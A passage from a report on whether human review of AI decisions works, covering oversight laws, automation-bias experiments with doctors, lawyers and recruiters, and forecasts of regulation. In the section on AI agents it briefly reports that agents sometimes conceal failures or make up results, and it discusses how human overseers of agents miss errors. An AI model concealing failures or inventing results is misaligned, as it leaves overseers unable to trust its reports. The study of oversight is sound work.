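3. Software has no licence to lose.
4. So a licensed person should do the work or answer for it.

Critics of licensing object to the conclusion because the same rule protects professionals' incomes by keeping out cheaper competitors. The profession that benefits often has a large say in writing the rule. Clients who can't afford a professional, such as many of the small businesses that use the AI law firm Garfield, may then get no help.

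A profession can have a self-interest in the rule and still be right about safety. It is better to judge the rule by whether software can ever qualify for an exception, as it can with England's solicitors' regulator and in Utah's pilots, but not under Illinois's therapy law or California's SB 574. A regulator can test software and withdraw its approval, just as it can withdraw a licence, so the first two premises justify independent quality control more than they justify requiring a human practitioner.

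Supporters also say oversight creates trust. Johann Laux, the Oxford researcher who co-wrote the critique of the AI Act's rule on automation bias, said on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. Companies like this because people are more likely to use a system they trust. But as Laux pointed out, the trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective, and a patient who believes a doctor has checked her prescription may be less careful herself.

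### How oversight can excuse a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

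Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Green thinks the court should have examined whether COMPAS was good enough to use at all.

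After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the technology's suppliers and the police chief shifted the blame to the investigators. The chief told a television programme that the technology had not failed. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

These cases show people using human oversight as an excuse after something has gone wrong. They are weaker evidence that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems, because Detroit might have bought the technology anyway. Green's complaint that none of the surveyed policies precisely defined "meaningful" involvement is also partly out of date, because Britain now has a statutory test and draft guidance on how to meet it. But Green also wants evidence that such involvement improves decisions, which a definition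 doesn't provide.

Green would replace these policies with "institutional oversight". In the first of two stages, an agency would have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, whether the use is justified would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
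|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or wholly automated | Mostly or wholly human, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or wholly human, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps | Wholly human |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency must first show by experiment that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with lay volunteers, because such trials are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would use the tool. In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need similar approval from the city council before they can use surveillance technology.

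Private employers have no city council to approve their use of such software. The nearest equivalents are in Adams-Prassl's proposals, which would make employers consult workers' representatives before introducing it and publish a yearly assessment of its effects. Consultation is weaker than approval because the employer can go ahead even if the representatives object.

Laux would keep human overseers but advises organisations to plan for them to fail. This "institutionalised distrust" borrows from democracies, which hold regular elections and divide power because officials may be incompetent or self-interested. Laux derives six principles from this idea: justification, fixed terms, collective decisions, limited powers, the ability to challenge decisions, and transparency. An organisation could, for example, rotate its outside auditors so that none of them has to please it to get repeat work.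 The principles can conflict, because a new auditor knows less about the system than the previous one.

Laux would also like researchers to test overseers. On the podcast, Laux described an overseer who receives two sheets of paper about bias and errors. Her employer can record that she has been trained, but only a test would show whether she follows the instructions. Laux concedes that testing every policy this way would be slow and costly.

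Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". It makes literal sense for a remotely operated machine, which sends information to an operator and receives commands back. Most decision software has no such loop, so the phrase leaves unclear what the person sees, when she can step in and whether stepping in makes any difference. Cigna's doctors, for example, were in the loop but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Wilson and colleagues compare the phrase's use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They have not measured how often companies mislead people in this way, but they suggest asking any company that uses the phrase what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

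### Alternatives to a compulsory reviewer

Suppose software at a large retailer recommends 1,000 dismissals a year, and 20 of them are wrong. Lawmakers could require a person to review all 1,000 recommendations, or they could take a different approach.

| Alternative | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | The retailer learns the error rate, and can fix or reject the tool | Any errors that remain still cost people their jobs |
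| Outcome audits | An auditor might notice that most of the 20 had taken sick leave | The audit comes after the dismissals |
| Strict liability | The retailer compensates the workers even if it was careful | Workers must discover the error and bring a claim |
| Appeal only | A person reconsiders the cases of those who complain | Most of the 20 may never complain |

Letting workers appeal is by far the cheapest option for the retailer and probably protects the fewest people. If workers appealed at the 5% rate Cigna expected for its denials, only one of the 20 would do so.

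Strict liability lets the company choose its own safeguards. If reviewers cost less than the harm they prevent, a company that pays for all the harm has a reason to hire them without a mandate. But damages can't undo a fatal dose, and the incentive depends on the company actually having to pay. *Humans Outside the Loop* identifies contracts that limit liability as one of the obstacles to recovering damages, and Doctronic's original terms in Utah are an example of such a contract.

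Testing and audits are better than a reviewer at finding patterns across many cases, but they give the worker nobody to talk to. They would probably do more good than compulsory approval for routine, reversible decisions if lawmakers combined them with liability and a right of appeal. The case for having a person approve decisions beforehand is stronger when the harm is hard to undo or important facts are missing from the record. Even then, Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers in the same article to regulate the whole system of person and software instead of just adding a person.

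### Why human review is politically attractive

A requirement can become law for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. For example, unions, which have an interest in making dismissals harder, sponsored SB 947. Their support helps explain how far the bill got, but it is not evidence for or against it.

Visible failures also create demand for human review, even when people were already involved. Doctors signed Cigna's denials, and lawyers signed the briefs that cited invented cases. These scandals are good evidence that something needed to change, but not that adding a person would have been enough.

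Human review is also an easy compromise. Green observes that it seems to let governments keep the benefits of algorithms while guarding against the dangers. An agency can adopt the software it wants, and legislators can say that they have protected the public. Testing is harder to agree on because it might show that the agency shouldn't use the software at all.

Opinion polls also offer some support for compulsory oversight, but the evidence is limited. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 American adults whether they would favour or oppose employers using AI to make final hiring decisions, and 71% were opposed and 7% in favour. The survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so many respondents had probably never used a chatbot. Their answers also don't show that they would prefer a hurried manager to a well-tested tool, or accept slower decisions in return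 for human review.

The Regulatory Review suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions by government, may eventually demand decisions by AI. That would weaken political support for compulsory review, but it wouldn't answer the dignity argument, because a worker wrongly accused of fraud would still need a person to hear her side.

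## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output, sometimes because of automation bias, or by overruling a correct one. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the opposite bias, a tendency to reject even accurate software.

Automation bias can take two forms, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite contrary information, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. A pharmacist who looks closely only at the prescriptions her software flags may avoid errors of commission but still approve a dangerous dose that it did not flag.

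### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects 40% of the errors, which removes 80. She also overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98. The number of errors rises from 200 to 218.

She fails the break-even condition given earlier for mistakes that are equally bad, *c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*). Here *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is her catch rate and *f* is the share of correct decisions she overturns. Dividing both sides by *f* × *e* gives *c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*. To meet it, she must be much more likely to overturn a wrong decision than a correct one, and how much more likely depends only on the error rate.

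| Software's error rate | How many times likelier she must be to overturn a wrong decision than a correct one | Most correct decisions she can overturn if she catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 2% | 49 | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.2% |

The reviewer in the example was 40 times more likely, which would be excellent with the first system but is not quite enough with the second. Better software also makes errors harder to catch. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice to doctors, points out that people may stop noticing the mistakes of a system that is usually right.

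An error rate near 2% is realistic for some tasks. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Only 32 observations became less accurate after pathologists saw the AI's answer, and 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. These specialists worked well with an accurate system, but the figures don't show how many of its 120 errors they caught.

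### Doctors and AI advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with CORA, a program the researchers built to answer questions about skin disease, citing guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

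That result is a large improvement for a doctor who would otherwise work alone, but it is much less encouraging as a test of human review. The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%.

| | CORA was right (644) | CORA was wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer was right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer was wrong | 67 | 61 |

The doctors avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. They made 128 errors in total, compared with the 92 they would have made by always accepting its answer. To match CORA's accuracy, given its error rate, they needed to be seven times as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one, but they were only about three times as likely.

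The experiment does not justify leaving dermatologists out of these decisions. The questions came from public test sets, which may have been in the model's training data. On open-ended questions about newer cases, CORA was right only 62% of the time when it ran on Llama 4, the type of model used in the experiment. The doctors also had only the information on the screen, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient.

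When doctors had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one seemed to. These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a source that appears to support a wrong answer can mislead a professional who checks it.

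People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

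The average covers all six cases, so the loss in the three with errors was probably larger. But a current model would rarely be wrong in half of its answers, so the trial shows how easily wrong advice misleads doctors but is weak evidence of whether AI helps them overall.

Experience offers some protection. Non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a problem for any organisation that assigns routine checking to its most junior staff.

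### Do people and AI do better together?

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination usually outperformed the better of the two when that was the person, and did worse when it was the AI.

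Trials since then mostly fit this pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an early trial of GPT-4 in which doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors clearly benefited from AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but still did not reliably beat the AI alone.

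Doctors seem to be getting more out of AI than they did in 2024, but there is little sign that they improve much on what it does alone on written cases. These cases favour the software because somebody has already questioned the patient and selected the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work in practice.

Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that supported patients' visits to specialists. The researchers tested whether they could tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received its help, and did barely better than chance. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show that they caught its mistakes, since the notes would also look the same if they had ignored it.

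### Lawyers and judges

There is much less experimental evidence about lawyers, but their failures are easier to find. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown every year despite better models and court sanctions. Like Charlotin's database, the count includes filings by people without a lawyer and can't show how often lawyers fail to check citations. If AI use grew faster than the number of bad filings, lawyers could be checking more carefully than before.

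Liu and colleagues also tested whether software could do the checking. They inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5 caught 84.4%, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. A lawyer with a long brief could still use it to choose which citations to look up first. It missed almost one error in six, so it would be a poor replacement for the lawyer, though newer models may do better.

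*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in Pakistan's trial courts. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first received an AI assistant and training on how to use it, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly.

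Falling appeals are only weak evidence of accuracy, because a litigant may not spot an error or be able to afford an appeal. The study did not count the assistant's mistakes or how many the judges caught. Its most useful finding for oversight is that judges with specific training used the assistant more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions. Wrong answers to those questions take longer to detect. A summary can also leave out something important, but a judge who has read the file has a fair chance of noticing. The training may have helped mainly by reducing the number of errors the judges had to catch.

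### Recruiters and discriminatory recommendations

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game about repaying a loan, and used the results to train software to predict how well someone would do. In 2023, a group of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then chose between pairs of these people as job or loan applicants, and earned more if they chose well.

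One group decided without AI. A second got recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. A third got recommendations from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. Participants followed the generic, discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. They slightly favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair system, and favoured men with the generic one. The generic system also made them less likely to choose Italians.

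Even when a system clearly preferred one applicant, however, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system, and overruling the software did not remove its discrimination.

Participants who followed the generic system had a partial excuse. The researchers paid them for accuracy, and the system made more accurate predictions, at least on the data the researchers used to build it. But real recruiters face similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

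The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that summarised the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. This is a fair conclusion about people who decide one pair at a time, but the experiment did not test analysts who compare hundreds of outcomes. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regular monitoring of that kind.

### The Swedish mammography trial

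AI produced better results in a Swedish breast-screening trial that used it to decide how much human attention each case received. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Sweden's screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each scan for risk. Most scans then had one reader, and those with the highest scores had two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

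The trial randomised almost 106,000 women. Sánchez gives the main results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group had 44% fewer readings to do. The groups did not differ significantly in cancers diagnosed between screenings, and the results were enough to show that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

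This arrangement differs in two ways from having a person approve every output. The radiologist examined the scan, so she had evidence independent of the software and could find a cancer it had scored as low-risk. The software also directed the second reader to the scans where another look was most likely to matter. A manager who confirms a productivity score has neither advantage, since she may see little beyond the score and spends the same few minutes on every case.

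The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and had no group in which the AI decided alone. It shows that AI can improve a system that people run, but it does not prove that people catch AI's errors.

Radiologists are susceptible to automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong instead of correct, accuracy fell from 80% to about 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment was small and simulated, but it suggests that the Swedish results came more from how the programme used AI than from any special quality of its staff.

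### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer can catch errors only while she can still do the work herself. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues raised doubts about whether doctors keep that ability once they use AI routinely. They compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics began routinely using it to spot growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

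A drop of six percentage points could mean missed cancers. But the study compared two periods without a control group, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Sánchez treats the drop as a signal that needs confirmation.

A newer study did not confirm the earlier finding. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

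| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. The margin of error for the experienced doctors only just excludes a relative fall as large as the one in the Polish study, and the two studies measured different growths. Most of the doctors used AI for only about 100 to 300 procedures, and some of the less experienced ones did very few procedures after it was removed. Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven, and several years of use could have effects that neither study would show.

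The Norwegian results also show that experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from AI, so a hospital that required them to use it would add cost without finding more polyps.

### Agents that carry out long tasks

The experiments described so far gave people one answer at a time. An AI agent can take dozens or hundreds of steps by itself, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is 63%.

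The overseer can approve each step or examine the finished work. If she approves each step, she will on average face 99 harmless requests for every harmful one, and she may stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this approval fatigue. If she waits until the end, an agent may already have deleted a file or sent private data to the wrong person. The record of its actions may also be too long to read, and it may be inaccurate because agents sometimes conceal failures or make up results.

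People take shortcuts when they review a machine's work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who trusted an AI agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are reasonable ways to save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss the problem.

Suppose an AI agent prepares a disciplinary case against an employee. It gathers her records, chooses colleagues to compare her with, calculates that she is slow and drafts a warning for a manager to approve. The manager can check every figure in the draft and still miss the most important decision, the choice of colleagues. A law that requires a person to review the final decision doesn't ensure that anyone reviews that choice.

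Mitchell and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automation gives operators less practice and so leaves them less able to take over when it fails. They add that companies often train AI on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever is smooth and easy to skim, training may produce more output of that kind, which is even harder to oversee.

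This feedback loop is plausible, but the paper is a position paper and does not test it. Some of its evidence is programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, and the Norwegian colonoscopy results suggest that loss of skill is not inevitable. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are different because users have to authorise actions rather than judge search results. They are probably right about the difference, but it doesn't follow that people can't adapt. People may, however, have to do so while agents are changing quickly.

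### What has improved review in tests

Explanations are the most popular remedy and have a poor record. *AI Consilium* reports that when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI advice, visual explanations did not remove the harm to the clinicians' accuracy. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as CORA's citations sometimes did. It is more useful if it points to something the reviewer can check quickly and independently.

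General warnings and courses also seem to help little. The recruiters knew that their system discriminated, and the doctors in Pakistan had taken 20 hours of training. The training for Pakistan's judges may have worked better because it taught them which tasks to give the assistant.

Warnings about particular cases are more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half also saw the chatbot's accuracy in earlier tests and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

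That is a useful gain, though the true figure could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The trial tested both aids together, so it can't show which one helped. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error, so if they all share the same weakness, it will be green when the doctor needs a warning. If most of the gain came from the lights, an organisation might get a similar benefit by having the models check one another and sending only the cases where they disagree to a person.

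Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the machine's answer should keep that answer from shaping their first impression. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, designs that made people think first, including this one, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. The participants were members of the public making simple choices about food, and they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Judging first also doesn't fully protect against over-reliance. The doctors in the CORA study had all recorded their own answers before seeing CORA's, but they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong.

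The larger drawback is that reviewers who judge every case from scratch save little or no time by using the software. Having them judge only a random sample of cases blind would keep most of the time savings.

A good way to test reviewers is to plant known mistakes in their queues and count how many they catch. Airports test their screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They present no trial showing that this improves the review of AI, although people probably look harder when they expect to find something.

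The method needs a fair number of cases. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The organisation must also count the correct decisions she overturns, or it may reward someone who rejects almost everything. It must remove the planted errors before they affect anyone. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance.

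Indirect evidence supports limiting reviewers' caseloads. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to deal with at once. The reasoning for breaks and rotation between tasks is similar. This evidence doesn't establish how many cases an hour are too many, and the limit will differ between reviewing blood tests and reviewing dismissals. An employer could find its limit by planting errors at several working speeds and measuring when reviewers start to miss more of them.

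## How far the requirement is likely to spread

Legislatures can require human review even if reviewers catch few errors, so the spread of such rules depends at least as much on politics and cost as on the experimental results. The prediction that "oversight will become a requirement" is too vague to test, because any new law could be cited as confirmation, so this section splits it into four testable claims. The percentages below are rough judgements.

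| Claim | Test, by the end of 2029 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| More jurisdictions | At least three more US states have laws in force that require a person to take part when software drives a dismissal | 70% |
| More kinds of decision | The EU or a US state adopts a new law that requires a person to set pay or to reject job applicants | 50% |
| Stricter review | A law sets a minimum review time, a limit on caseloads or a test of reviewers with planted errors | 20% |
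| Real enforcement | Regulators or courts have acted against at least 20 organisations whose reviewers took part only on paper | 35% |

Spread to more jurisdictions is the most likely development. California, Italy and the ILO adopted rules in 2026, and legislators in New York and New Jersey are considering bills like California's. But Britain loosened its general rule the same year.

Hiring is the hardest decision to bring under the requirement. SB 947 leaves out job applicants and Italy's decree leaves out most of recruitment, probably because employers reject far more people than they dismiss. The EU's planned Quality Jobs Act offers the best chance of including hiring, if it covers algorithmic management.

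Stricter review looks unlikely because bills have become less strict. SB 947 first required an independent investigation but ended up requiring a check that can use the software's own data. The overdue EU standard on oversight could include a caseload limit, but companies would not have to follow it.

Courts already enforce the requirement against lawyers through fines and suspensions. For organisations, the Uber ruling is still unusual, and several of the new duties start only in 2027, which leaves little time for cases before the end of 2029.

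### Published forecasts

The best-argued forecast concerns jobs rather than legal requirements. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. They reason by analogy with factories, where machines took over the manual labour and people moved on to monitoring assembly lines and checking quality. They expect market forces to drive most of the change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using, and regulation to play a supporting role.

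Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to approve every decision. They argue that in most settings this would greatly reduce the benefits of automation, so approvers would end up approving decisions without properly checking them, or a less safe competitor would win. They prefer audits, monitoring and "circuit breakers" that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. If they are right, more people will work in oversight but a smaller share of decisions will be reviewed by a person, which gives little support for a law like SB 947.

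A little evidence for the forecast comes from inside the AI industry. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working weeks the company's researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. However, this is only one company, growth picked up after a security incident in July, and safety research is a different job from checking a machine's output.

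The forecast assumes that people who use AI will stay about as capable as AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is false in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real jobs are like chess. The experiment with CORA gives reason to doubt the assumption, because doctors who could overrule CORA made more mistakes than it made alone. The forecast probably depends most on how many tasks turn out to be like chess.

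*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the factory comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to brain power, and the post asks what will be left for them once machines replace that too. It raises this as a question more than a forecast, and its author worries about having misread the essay. But it does identify a weakness in the comparison, since a factory supervisor usually understood the product well enough to see that the machine had spoiled it. Narayanan's later talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, answers that capability alone doesn't determine what organisations deploy.

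Oversight could also fade because people do not miss it. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) lists cash machines and dishwashers among the tools that work without oversight, and few customers would want a bank clerk to approve each withdrawal. However, a cash machine's mistakes are easy to spot and reverse, and a mistaken dismissal seldom is.

Some researchers expect a much faster and worse outcome. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario AI 2027, who now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, to happen in 2027. Human review would then fail, whatever the law required, because people could no longer follow the work. Many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested, according to the article.

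Forecasts from lawyers and advisers deserve less weight, because more regulation means more business for them. In National Law Review, one law firm tells employers across the United States to expect more regulation, reasoning that California often moves early and other states are already active. *Five Predictions for Workforce Regulation by 2035*, a practitioner's newsletter, predicts that employers will have to disclose AI's influence and record how they reached each decision, but not that a person will have to approve each one. It gives no probabilities, and its reference list still contains a note advising the author which sources would support the argument.

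Employer-side lawyers at Littler said they expected dozens of countries to ratify the ILO's platform convention. Their forecast is more useful because anyone can check it and because they were predicting an outcome their clients did not want.

### What spreads the rules

Legislatures copy one another. Within about a year of Illinois's therapy law, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont had passed similar ones. Rules also spread from one group of workers to another. The EU bans platforms from predicting whether workers will exercise their rights, and Adams-Prassl takes this ban as a model for every workplace.

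Legislatures can copy weaker rules as easily as stronger ones. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A legislature that wants to act on AI without upsetting employers can now use that law as a template.

Multinational employers may adopt the strictest rule everywhere so that they need only one procedure. Ius Laboris' *Managing the Machine*, a survey of 29 employment-law firms, suggests that some employers in the Middle East and non-EU Europe already treat EU-style safeguards as a gold standard. This finding is based on lawyers' impressions of their clients rather than a count of employers.

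The effect is likely to be stronger for software than for reviewers. A vendor that has built an override button for Europe can sell the same version elsewhere at almost no extra cost. A reviewer costs money for every case she reads, so an employer has good reason to hire reviewers only where the law requires them. The EU's design duties will therefore probably spread further than Italy's rule on dismissals.

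Courts can extend the oversight requirement without a new statute. If most careful employers and hospitals check a system's output, a judge may treat failure to check as negligence. The National Law Review article already advises employers everywhere to document human review of AI recommendations on hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and courts can gradually adopt such advice as the standard they apply.

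EU countries must also bring a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the directive helps injured people by requiring companies to disclose evidence and letting courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases. It could help a patient who received the wrong dose, but it doesn't compensate a worker for lost wages. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

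Bauer reports that exclusions for generative AI entered the insurance market in January 2026, which could weaken what might have been a strong influence on the spread of human oversight. Insurers that pay for AI's mistakes have a reason to ask who checks them, but they have little reason to inspect anyone's review process if they exclude those losses. In Bauer's model, a supplier proves that its human backup is real by promising to pay heavily if it fails. If insurance is unavailable for long enough, the market for such promises can collapse and not recover when cover returns. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated the model's values rather than taking them from data on actual contracts, so this lasting damage is a theoretical possibility.

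### What holds them back

Delay has been the most common obstacle. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027, and platform workers in any country that missed this month's deadline must wait for national law. Newsom's veto of SB 7 delayed California's law by a year and led to a narrower statute. The tests above run to 2029 because in each case a rule survived, but in a weaker or later form.

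The EU's effort to simplify its digital rules reflects competition between countries as well as a desire for less paperwork. Ius Laboris sees it as a sign of pressure for a more "innovation-friendly" approach. Its EU member firms mostly wanted time to see how existing laws worked before legislators added more, and some firms in the wider survey wanted no new rules at all.

International competition is likely to be less of an obstacle to regulating decisions about workers than to regulating AI development. A company can train a model in another country, but it can't easily move a warehouse to avoid reviewing dismissals. Competition between firms is the more immediate problem, because an employer that pays for careful review may lose business to one that doesn't. A law that binds both removes that disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where companies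 neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides California's new laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the main attempts to do so in the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. In the order, signed in December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened states with "onerous" laws with the loss of some federal broadband money.

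Lawsuits can put pressure on states to change their AI laws even when no statute requires it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the rewrite, but other states will have noticed the lawsuits.

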